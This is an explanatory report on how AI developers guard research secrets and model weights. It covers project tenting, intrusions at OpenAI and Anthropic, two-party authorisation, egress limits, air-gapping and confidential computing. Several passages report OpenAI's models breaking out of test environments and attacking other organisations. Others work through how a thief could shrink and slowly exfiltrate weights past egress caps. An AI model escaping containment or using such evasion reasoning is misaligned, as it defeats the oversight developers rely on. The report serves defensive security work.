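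The risk was far greater for a time, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation. At a building with 3,000 entries a day, even the lower amount of damages would in theory have come to $3 million a day. The state legislature changed the act in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. The act applies to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, so it offers little protection to an engineer who scans her finger in San Francisco.

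That engineer has to rely on California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. It has fully covered employees, applicants and contractors since 1 January 2023, which may be why OpenAI issued such a detailed staff policy a month later. An employer must tell people what kinds of data it collects and why, but it does not need their permission to take a fingerprint. California residents can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and OpenAI lists these rights in its policy. The right to delete has exceptions, including one for data that a company reasonably needs for security. That exception may well cover an employee who still uses the door, but someone who left last year has a much better case for deletion.

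In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of biometric data to identify someone unless one of a list of exceptions applies. The two that matter most at work are for the person's explicit consent and for an employer's obligations or rights under employment law. The employment-law exception applies only as far as EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the use of the data.

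Consent counts only if the employee gives it freely. European regulators consider this unlikely in most dealings between employers and staff, since employees who depend on their salary may be afraid to refuse. Consent can still be valid if the employee can refuse without facing any negative consequences. At an office door, that would mean offering a badge or another method that works about as well, and not treating people who choose it as difficult.

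OpenAI's global notice reflects these rules. For staff in the EU and the UK, the company says it relies on consent to handle sensitive data only in exceptional cases, and promises that agreeing is never a condition of employment. It lists the other exceptions it may rely on but does not link any of them specifically to biometric door checks.

If OpenAI copied its reported San Francisco rooms in Dublin, with doors that open only to a fingerprint, employees who work in them could not refuse the scan and still do their jobs, so their consent would hardly be free. OpenAI would have to find support in national law or provide another way in. National rules can allow such doors. France's regulator, for example, accepts biometric access control under certain conditions.

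### When a fingerprint leaks

Employees have a practical reason to care about these rules, because a company can't replace a leaked fingerprint. The State of AI makes the same point about the face data that Anthropic collects from users. After a leak, the company can switch to iris scans, but a former employee may still have to use the same fingerprint at her next employer's door, on her phone and at a border.

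Fingerprints were never secret, but that is only partly reassuring, because a thief can break into a central database from another continent. Copying a print from a glass requires getting near the person who held it.

It is better to keep each biometric template on the employee's own phone, security key or badge than in a central database, which could be stolen. This may also have a legal advantage. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprints and face data that users kept on their own devices. The case concerned a manufacturer and its customers, so an employer that requires staff to use such a device cannot be sure of the same result.

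Checking fingerprints on employees' phones benefits the employee more than the company, because the company can't be sure whose finger unlocked the phone. For a room that holds model weights, a signed biometric template stored only on the employee's badge is probably a better compromise. The employee can hand in that only copy when she leaves the company.

In its 2023 US policy, OpenAI does not specify where it stores biometric templates. It promises to keep personal information only as long as necessary and, after someone leaves, to retain or destroy it under the company's records policy and the law. A former employee in California would have to ask OpenAI to find out whether it still has her fingerprint.

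## Dividing research information by project

A fingerprint reader can keep an employee out of a lab, but much of what she could steal is in files and messages she can open from any desk. A developer that wants to protect its research secrets therefore also has to limit what each employee can read. Developers usually do this by restricting access to individual projects, which OpenAI reportedly calls "tenting". Staff the company has formally admitted to a project are "read in".

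### How a company closes off a project

Suppose a developer starts work on a new training method. It names a project owner, usually the lead researcher, who lists the people who need the details. Anyone else who wants to join has to ask the owner and give a reason. Rank alone shouldn't be enough. In City AM's account of tenting, OpenAI closes some projects even to senior staff.

The list has no effect until administrators apply it to the places that hold the information. The project gets its own code repository (which stores programs and their change history), a private channel in the company's messaging app, and a folder for documents and results. Ideally one list governs all three. Otherwise an engineer who changes teams may lose access to the code but stay in the chat channel where her old colleagues discuss it.

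The team also picks a codename. Staff outside the project will see it on meeting invitations and invoices, so it shouldn't hint at the subject. A codename stops people from learning about the project by accident, but it does little to stop a colleague who can open the files.

Conversations are harder to restrict than files, which software can open only for people on an access list. The company can only set rules about where staff may discuss the project and trust them to comply.

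Finally, administrators have to revoke access for people who change teams or leave. This step is easy to neglect because employees rarely complain about being able to open files they don't need. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lists "forgotten permissions" among the old security gaps that AI models make easier to find and exploit. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

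### OpenAI's "Strawberry" project

The best-known tent surrounded o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. The details come from the unnamed sources in the Financial Times report of July 2025. Tenting separated teams' code, data and conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay adds that only staff cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office. A weakness of this rule is that uncleared staff nearby could overhear them.

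"You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, which suggests that a single access list covered the whole project. An engineer who needed one piece of the training code would then have needed access to all of Strawberry. The owner would have had to either refuse, which would stall the engineer's work, or give another person access to far more than they needed.

The same person said that more people at OpenAI were later read in on the things they needed "without being read in on others". OpenAI seems to have moved from one access list per project to separate lists for parts of a project. This matches access more closely to each job, but every extra list needs an owner and someone to keep it up to date.

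*Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 blog post by a former OpenAI engineer, gives a little first-hand support. It describes a very secretive company with a handful of Slack messaging workspaces, each with different permissions. The engineer also writes that they couldn't tell anyone in detail about their work, although this may refer to people outside the company. The post is stronger evidence that OpenAI divided its chat than that it divided research information by project.

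### METR's published rules

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for developers and governments, published a much more detailed description of its rules for closing off a project. Developers sometimes give METR access to unreleased models, so it has to protect some of the same secrets as they do.

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted level covers information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and which company made them. Only the researchers directly involved have access to it. More staff can see METR's own test methods, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

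The names of Slack channels and documents begin with their secrecy level, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. METR also manages channel membership centrally, so staff can't add people themselves.

When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They also say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Because they always use the codename, they don't have to work out each time who else is listening.

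Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. METR also makes a secret copy of its testing software for each evaluation, although its core team can access the original and parts of it are public. The copy is presumably secret because changes to the software can reveal what the new model can do. For example, if engineers add support for video, a colleague can guess that the model handles video.

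METR's list of easy mistakes is probably the most useful part for other organisations. One mistake is putting sensitive information in the title of a calendar event, which the screen outside the meeting room will display. Another is confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If an employee says no about three models and declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can infer that METR has access to the fourth. Staff can also reveal information by betting on public prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of.

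New METR employees practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong, and praises staff who handle secrets carefully. Its administrators normally grant and remove access as people's roles change, and a periodic review is meant to catch any permissions they missed.

METR wrote these rules mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and through its computer systems. It describes protection against insiders as a further benefit, since each person knows less. METR does not say how many slips its log contains, so outsiders can't judge how well the rules work. The rules would be harder to follow at a developer, because an evaluation of one model ends, whereas a new training method may go into every later product, and each product team will want to know how it works.

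### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI's tents covered only part of its research. In November 2026, Reuters reported complaints from five people who described a far more open arrangement. According to the Reuters text in The Indian Express, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

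Many software companies keep their code in a monorepo, a single shared repository, so that an engineer can fix a fault once for everyone and reuse what other teams have written. But anyone on the repository's access list can reach a very large amount of code.

Reuters reported that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some would-be attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through it. Suppose such a repository holds 100,000 files. A thief reading one file a minute would need about 200 working days to read them all, while a hundred agents reading at the same speed would finish in about 17 hours. The company could still notice that much reading in its logs, but a patient thief could have the agents search for a few promising terms and open very few files.

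OpenAI told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two press accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have put a project such as o1 in a tent and left most other code in the monorepo.

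It is good that the monorepo holds no weights, but it could still hold research secrets. People familiar with OpenAI's architecture described it as a large repository of the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, according to *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. They also did not think it held the weights. OpenAI and these sources seem to disagree about how much a thief could learn from the rest. Outsiders can't resolve this, partly because "critical details" is such a vague phrase.

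A break-in at OpenAI shows how an outsider can use an employee's access. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron found a fault in the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. They used it to obtain sign-in tokens, which keep a user logged in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee's ChatGPT account could read OpenAI's code on GitHub, so the researchers used the chatbot to open files in the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds code for many projects. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

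The researchers said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. To prove they had access, they had the chatbot suggest a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata about private repositories. The company then restricted the permissions of the forum's tokens and revoked the affected ones.

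The researchers took over an account without going near the office, so a fingerprint scan at the door could not have helped. The account was already on an access list, but a narrower list would have limited how much code they could open with it.

Employees' AI assistants make such lists more important. In August 2026 Brockman wrote that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack, in a remark that Willison reposted. In the version OpenAI sells to businesses, these connections follow the permissions in Slack and Google Drive, including the membership of private channels, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Reportedly Trialling ChatGPT Connectors for Slack and Google Drive*. If OpenAI's internal tools work the same way, an assistant shows employees only what they already had permission to see. However, old permissions that both administrators and employees had forgotten used to be mostly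 harmless, and an assistant can now use them to find files that employees never knew they were allowed to read.

### Intrusions into Slack

Staff also reveal research secrets when they discuss their work, and at AI developers much of that discussion is in writing. Former OpenAI employees told Palazzolo that everyone at the company constantly discusses their work on Slack (*The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*). Finished code often doesn't explain why a method works or which alternatives failed, but an intruder may learn both by reading the right channel.

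In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The hacker took details from employees' discussions of the company's latest technology but did not reach its core code, according to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?*. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, and The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. The hacker was a private individual, but some employees worried that a foreign government could do the same, according to GZERO Media's *oh btw openai got hacked and didnt tell us*.

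Reuters added in 2026 that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only the Slack channels open to the whole company. If both statements are right, the contents of the restricted channels stayed safe, but staff had discussed GPT-4 outside them, in channels that every employee could read.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he sent to some board members after the intrusion. Three people told Reuters that the memo was about the possibility of China infiltrating the company and studying its technology. The title was provocative, but an employee who thinks rivals can read everything has good reason to ask why so much of it is open to all staff.

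In the other major case, the security start-up Cathedral said in October 2026 that it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's software directly, without success. They then used AI agents to target the outside business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. In under 12 hours, the agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. This account comes from Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article.

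Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said these systems held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records, and that Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its reward programme for outside researchers by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum.

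Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae points out that Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and to businesses, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In its reported statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that Cathedral had read Slack messages about its models, the claim that matters most for research secrets. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Washington Post's request. He considered them serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software much better.

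If Cathedral's account is accurate, Anthropic's separation worked for code and weights but not for chat messages. Companies often connect other programs to their chat system, such as meeting schedulers and transcription services, and each connection may have its own permission to read messages. A channel's owner may limit it to 40 people without realising that a transcription service can also read it.

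OpenAI responded to Cathedral's success by hiring the company. In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, a post of 2 November 2026, OpenAI said that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own teams to test its defences, using OpenAI's models. A sprint is a short period in which staff drop other work to concentrate on one task. Reuters noted that OpenAI published the post after Reuters had asked it to comment on employees' complaints. OpenAI had not announced a start date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

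OpenAI had already put a quarter of its production engineers on defence that summer. Its *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people took part in a recent sprint. Brockman said the engineers had found and fixed a number of serious issues. Such work can uncover a permission that nobody intended, but it doesn't show whether 500 people should have one that was granted deliberately, because that depends on what their jobs require. The partnership also creates new insiders, since Cathedral's researchers will learn where OpenAI's defences are weak.

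### A hypothetical project with 150 people

Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees and gives 150 of them access to a secret project. If an attacker takes over the account of one employee chosen at random, the chance that the account has access to the project is 150 ÷ 4,000, or 3.75%. If every employee had access, the chance would be 100%.

With five such employees, the chance that at least one is on the list is:

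1 − (1 − 0.0375)^5 ≈ 0.17

With five random employees, the attacker has about a 17% chance that at least one is on the access list, and would need 19 for a better than even chance. Removing people from the list matters because it might grow to 600 names if the owner admits everyone who asks and nobody leaves. One random employee would then have a 15% chance of being on it, and the chance for five would rise to about 56%.

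Random choice is a fair model for some attacks. A criminal who sends the same fake login page to the whole company gets whoever falls for it, and Hacktron had to take whichever employees' tokens were on the forum's server. Spies, however, choose whom to recruit, and they can use research papers, conference programmes and professional profiles to work out who probably works on what. A planted job candidate will apply for the most useful team and can ask for a transfer if placed in the wrong one.

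An insider can also find the right people from within the company. According to a court filing that Reuters cites, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI had used an AI tool meant for staff to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and had looked for the OpenAI officials most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that a Saudi royal was in regular contact with him and had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These remain allegations, but none of the steps described required the engineer to be on the access list for a secret project.

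Suppose a recruiter's research makes each project member ten times as likely to become a target as any other employee. The chance that one compromised employee is on the list then rises from 3.75% to 28%:

| Compromised employees | Random choice, 150 on the list | Random choice, 600 on the list | Members ten times as likely, 150 on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75% | 15% | 28% |
| 5 | 17% | 56% | 81% |

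The factor of ten is invented, and a good intelligence service might do better. A list still makes recruiting a spy harder, because the recruiter has to find out who is on it and then win over one of 150 people instead of any of 4,000. This is also a reason to keep the list secret, because if every employee can look up the members of a private channel, an insider can pass on their names as targets.

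Dividing information by project also means that a spy inside one project doesn't automatically get access to the others. A short access list helps after a leak too, because investigators have 150 people to consider instead of 4,000. OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT that finds documents matching a leaked story and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The list of people with access is useless if the whole company could open the document.

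### Costs to research and safety review

Tenting slowed development at OpenAI and made it harder for teams to work together, according to the Financial Times' sources. No published account gives a figure for the delay. Some of it is time spent waiting for permission, and some is probably duplicated work, which is hard to measure because two teams that can't see each other's results don't know they have run the same failed experiment. A researcher outside the tent may also have the idea the team needs without either side finding out.

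Openness also helps companies hire. Reuters reports that AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Reuters' sources said some staff who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders concluded that management was more focused on keeping up with competitors than on security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and had acted decisively on the risks it found.

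Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much it slows research and how much rivals would gain from the leaks it prevents. If secrecy slows research by 10%, a company loses about five weeks a year. If a leak would give a rival a year's lead, preventing one such leak every ten years would roughly offset the delay. A company that expects leaks more often than that should accept the delay, but one that thinks its methods will become public within months anyway, through published papers or departing staff, has much less reason to. Nobody outside these companies knows the actual figures, and the companies may not know them either. Managers see delays but may never learn of a theft, so they will tend to underestimate the benefit of secrecy.

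A company can reduce the burden of dividing information by restricting only what a rival would most want. The idea behind a new training method might need to be limited to people on that project, while the code that loads data onto the chips could stay in the shared repository. Someone has to decide what to restrict, though, and a perceptive reader can sometimes infer the secret from the ordinary code around it.

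Safety review is harder to reconcile with secrecy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Reviewers can't do this properly from a summary. They may need to know how the team trained the model and to read its test records. If the project's owner controls the access list, the team under review can decide how much its reviewers see. Even an honest team, when busy, will easily persuade itself that the reviewers don't need a particular file.

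A company could give reviewers a right to see a project's information even if its owner objects. But a reviewer with access to ten secret projects is as useful to a spy as one ordinary member from each. To limit this risk, the company could assign different reviewers to each project and have them read the most sensitive material on supervised computers. It would then need more reviewers, and none of them would see a problem that appears only when someone compares two projects.

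Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can raise an alarm without being asked. The New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives in 2026 to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The article does not specify whether the two employees worked on the tests themselves. If they didn't, a strict tent might have kept them from knowing enough to object.

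A developer can also admit outside reviewers, as some do by giving METR access to unreleased models. METR uses codenames and separate copies of its software so that it can examine a secret model without telling its whole staff that the model exists. This weakens checking inside METR, because colleagues who are not on the evaluation can't read the model's answers and so can't confirm that the researchers interpreted them correctly.

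## Keeping model weights apart from staff and networks

Model weights are easier to guard than research ideas, which a developer protects mainly by choosing who hears about them. Anyone who understands an idea can leak it, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and few staff need the weight files. A developer can require staff to request access each time they need those files, and can restrict what the machines that store them can send out. Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI about how it does this.

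### One request for access

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has to find out why a model gives wrong answers after being moved to new chips. She suspects that the transfer damaged a file, so she needs to read the weights.

Standing access is permission that is always in force, so anyone who hijacks an account with standing access can do whatever its owner can at any time. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody have standing access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this rule, known as two-party authorisation, to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys.

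According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had automated its rule for access to model weights by May 2025. Engineers confirm their identity with a physical security key, write down why they need the weights, and wait for a second person to approve the request. Their permission later expires automatically.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists further conditions for access. Staff must use laptops that the company manages and has approved. Their requests must also come from an approved network location, so a thief can't use stolen credentials on his own computer. Anyone using a privileged cloud account must authenticate again every hour. Anthropic gathers its security logs in one place, where software searches them for unusual patterns.

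A thief who has an employee's password, security key and laptop still has to persuade a colleague to approve the access. The colleague can check the written reason for the request, and investigators can later compare that reason with what the employee opened.

The approval is probably the weakest step, because people get used to saying yes. Suppose 20 colleagues can approve requests and one of them never reads the reason. If the engineer can choose whom to ask, she can always choose him. If software picks the approver at random, she has a 1 in 20 chance of getting him, and the other 19 may question the request. Random choice also makes it harder for two employees to plan a theft together. Neither document specifies how Anthropic picks approvers, how long a permission lasts or how often approvers refuse. Anthropic cut part of its February description of this control from the public version,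 citing public safety.

The software that trains a model or answers users also reads the weights constantly, and no colleague could approve each read. An attacker who takes over this software can therefore reach the weights without filing a request. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some people evidently still had standing access nearly three years after Anthropic recommended against it, and the word "reduced" suggests that some still do. This doesn't necessarily break the 2025 rule, since an administrator may be able to maintain a machine without permission to read the weights on it, but administrators often know how to get around such limits.

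### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Two-party authorisation is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic first applied in May 2025 to its model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them and described the step as a precaution. Its main worry was that people with basic scientific training could use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards against such use.

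Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls in the standard. One is a software allowlist, which lets an employee's computer run only programs that the company has approved. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new ones. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the allowlist stops the program inside it from running. It does much less against a malicious employee, who can misuse approved programs such as a web browser or a file-transfer tool.

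Other controls cover changes to the code that protects the weights. Anyone who could secretly edit the approval software could make it approve their own requests. Anthropic requires its engineers to sign their changes cryptographically, requires extra reviews for some changes, and names a team responsible for each critical part of the code. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic also sets up decoys, which are fake systems or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access is suspicious.

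In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Every large company has some, for instance to let an engineer repair a failed system at night when no approver is awake. Anthropic did not publish how many it had. A few forgotten exceptions could matter more than one additional control. About 5.2% of its employees then worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the company expected the standard to require.

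Anthropic has since loosened the form of its commitment. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it found fixed lists of required controls too rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. The company could therefore replace two-party authorisation with something it considers equally good. It promises to report when its practices depart noticeably from those described in a risk report, usually in the next risk report. Outsiders can therefore follow such changes, but may learn of them only months later.

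The controls seem to have grown stricter. The February risk report lists ten notable ones, including a rule that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area. A second risk report, covering February to July, followed in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). At the end of August, Anthropic described a security drive that had begun in April, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. They cut standing access, made internal services verify each other's identity before exchanging data, and retired some services that different systems had shared. The last two changes make it harder for an intruder in one system to move to the next.

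### Egress limits and the size of the weights

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. Because model weights are so large, the cap makes them slow to copy out. Most controls in the ASL-3 standard are common at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considers egress limits more experimental.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A fast server connection carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, so a thief could send out the whole model in about 27 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, a thousandth of that speed, the same theft takes about 18.5 days.

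| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| The same weights, rounded to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Code archive | 50 megabytes | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Written description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | Almost nothing | 0.08 seconds |

A transfer that takes 27 minutes may finish before anyone reads an alert, but a security team has a fair chance of noticing one that takes 18 days. The cap on outbound data does almost nothing to protect research secrets, because a code archive that might hold years of work takes only 40 seconds to send out, and no practical limit could be low enough to prevent this.

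The cap works better when permissions expire. If the engineer's access lasts an hour, she can send out at most 4.5 gigabytes at the capped speed, or about 0.2% of the weights. Without the cap, she could send the whole model twice in that hour.

In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on how fast data can leave its systems preliminary. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker with deep access to those systems would struggle to take the weights unnoticed. In February 2026 it claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. It has not published the speeds it allows, so the figures in the table are illustrative. Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which was a useful side effect of the work.

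A thief can shorten the theft by making the file smaller. Ordinary compression saves little because weights look nearly random, but rounding each number is more effective. If the company stores every weight with 16 bits, a thief could round them all to 4 bits and usually still have a useful model at a quarter of the size, which would take 4.6 days to send. But the published files of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 already use only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so rounding them much further would probably damage the model. The thief also has to read and process all the weights inside the protected network, which gives the security team another chance to notice.

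A thief may copy the weights more slowly to avoid detection. A leak that uses 1% of a 10-megabit-per-second limit is hard to spot, but at that speed the full two terabytes would take about five years to copy. Even the rounded version would take 15 months, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model.

Outgoing traffic is much harder to limit on servers that answer the public, because they hold the weights in memory and must send out data all day. Suppose a developer's servers send users one terabyte of answers a day. That averages about 93 megabits a second, so a total cap of 10 megabits a second would block most of the answers. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of this traffic could take 10 gigabytes a day, enough to copy all 500 gigabytes of the rounded weights in 50 days. Instead of capping the traffic, the developer could compare it with the amount of text its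 models have produced and investigate any excess.

The cap also has to cover the network as a whole. If each of 100 machines is allowed to send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls all of them can move the full weights in under four and a half hours.

Network controls do not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. To prevent this, a developer needs locked server rooms, computers that refuse unknown drives, and encrypted storage, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. Anthropic lists encryption, layers of office security and the secure destruction of old storage media among its controls. Some of these measures also protect research secrets, although an employee can still photograph a screen or remember what she read.

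### Blocking traffic by default and keeping systems offline

An egress limit slows all outgoing data, while a deny-by-default rule restricts where data can go by blocking every outside connection except those on an approved list. If an engineer's program tries to send a file to a server that isn't on the list, the network drops the connection and can raise an alarm.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had adopted a rule that nothing could connect to the internet without explicit approval, and that it kept much of its proprietary technology on computers cut off from other networks. In a public statement on its defences, OpenAI says it uses access controls, egress controls and monitoring. This confirms the general approach but not the strict version the sources described.

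Anthropic has announced that by August 2026 it had set its computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which it trains and runs models, to block all outbound traffic by default.

The effectiveness of a rule that limits outbound traffic to approved addresses depends on which exceptions it allows. Engineers regularly need to download software from public sites, many of which also accept uploads. If the network allows all traffic to a popular code-hosting service, an insider can open a private account there and send files to it. A careful company approves particular actions as well as particular addresses, for instance by keeping its own copies of the software its engineers need, so their machines never have to contact the public site.

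An offline, or air-gapped, system has no connection to outside networks. People have to carry data in and out on drives, which someone should ideally check. This stops remote thieves unless they get help from an insider or infect a drive that someone later plugs in. It is also slow, and it can't work for every copy of the weights, because the servers that run ChatGPT or Claude have to receive questions and return answers. The "proprietary technology" that OpenAI reportedly keeps offline must be something other than the weights on those servers, perhaps unreleased models or stored copies. It evidently didn't include all of OpenAI's research code in July 2026, when outside researchers read some of it through an employee's ChatGPT account.

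Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on offline networks, and described its egress limits as a step towards that. The limits show which connections the work depends on, and the company would have to replace or give up each one before taking the network offline.

OpenAI tightened controls on its research networks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. The company first paused the use of its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

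OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. It has also designed its network controls so that taking over one program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. The company removed shared services that an attacker might exploit and reduced standing privileges, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but the same barriers also hinder people. An employee trying to smuggle out weights through a research program would also have to defeat two separate controls. OpenAI reported that the changes were very costly and delayed its research. In mid-August, a significant amount of work on Astra, then its most capable unreleased model, had yet to move to the stricter environment.

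### Encryption during computation

Encryption normally protects data while it is stored on a disk or moving across a network. To use the weights, however, a computer has to decrypt them and load them into memory. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy the weights, which is a particular concern when the computer belongs to a cloud provider.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a computer is using it. A specially built processor creates a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts everything it sends to the computer's main memory. Only the processor holds the key, so an administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data.

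The developer also has to know that the machine is what it claims to be, which it establishes in four steps:

1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
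4. If both are right, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this enclave can read.

If a technician has altered the software so that it copies the weights to a file, the fingerprint changes and the machine does not receive the key. The check does not detect faults in the approved software, which an attacker may still find and exploit. An attacker may also work out secrets from the processor's timing or power use, and anyone with physical access to the machine can attack the hardware. A malicious employee of the developer who can add a program to the approved list may be able to get the key without any of these attacks, so changes to that list need two-party authorisation as well.

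For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which work would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module built to hold weights, ranked eighth. Neither was among the six areas the experts considered most cost-effective, which suggests they expect both to be expensive.

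It is unclear how far the leading developers have got. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models, but does not specify whether the weights stay encrypted while the model runs. In July 2026, Anthropic advertised security projects that included a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model from training through public use. Anthropic called this an open question and said it had not committed to doing it. The company may already use confidential computing for part of that process, but it does not seem to have a complete system.

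### Research without access to the weights

The same advertisement describes experiments that would change how Anthropic's researchers work. Anthropic calls these "moonshot" projects and announced in April 2026 that it had launched them. Each lasts about six months and has criteria for success, and Anthropic expects some to fail.

Anthropic wants to use a mock research environment to measure how much productivity is lost under extreme isolation. Security engineers are to work alongside the teams that train and run models and record where their work breaks down. Much of that work would probably break down at first, because researchers download new software, look up error messages and ask AI assistants for help, and in an isolated environment each of these needs a checked route in or a local replacement. A record of what broke is more useful than a general impression that isolation is slow,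 because the company can use it to decide which tasks are worth isolating.

Another project is a prototype of a strict form of the restricted interface RAND recommended, in which even internal experiments run without direct access to the raw weights. This interface is enough for a researcher who only wants to test a model's answers. A researcher who wants to retrain a model could send in data and instructions, and the system could train the model and store the new weights where the researcher can't copy them.

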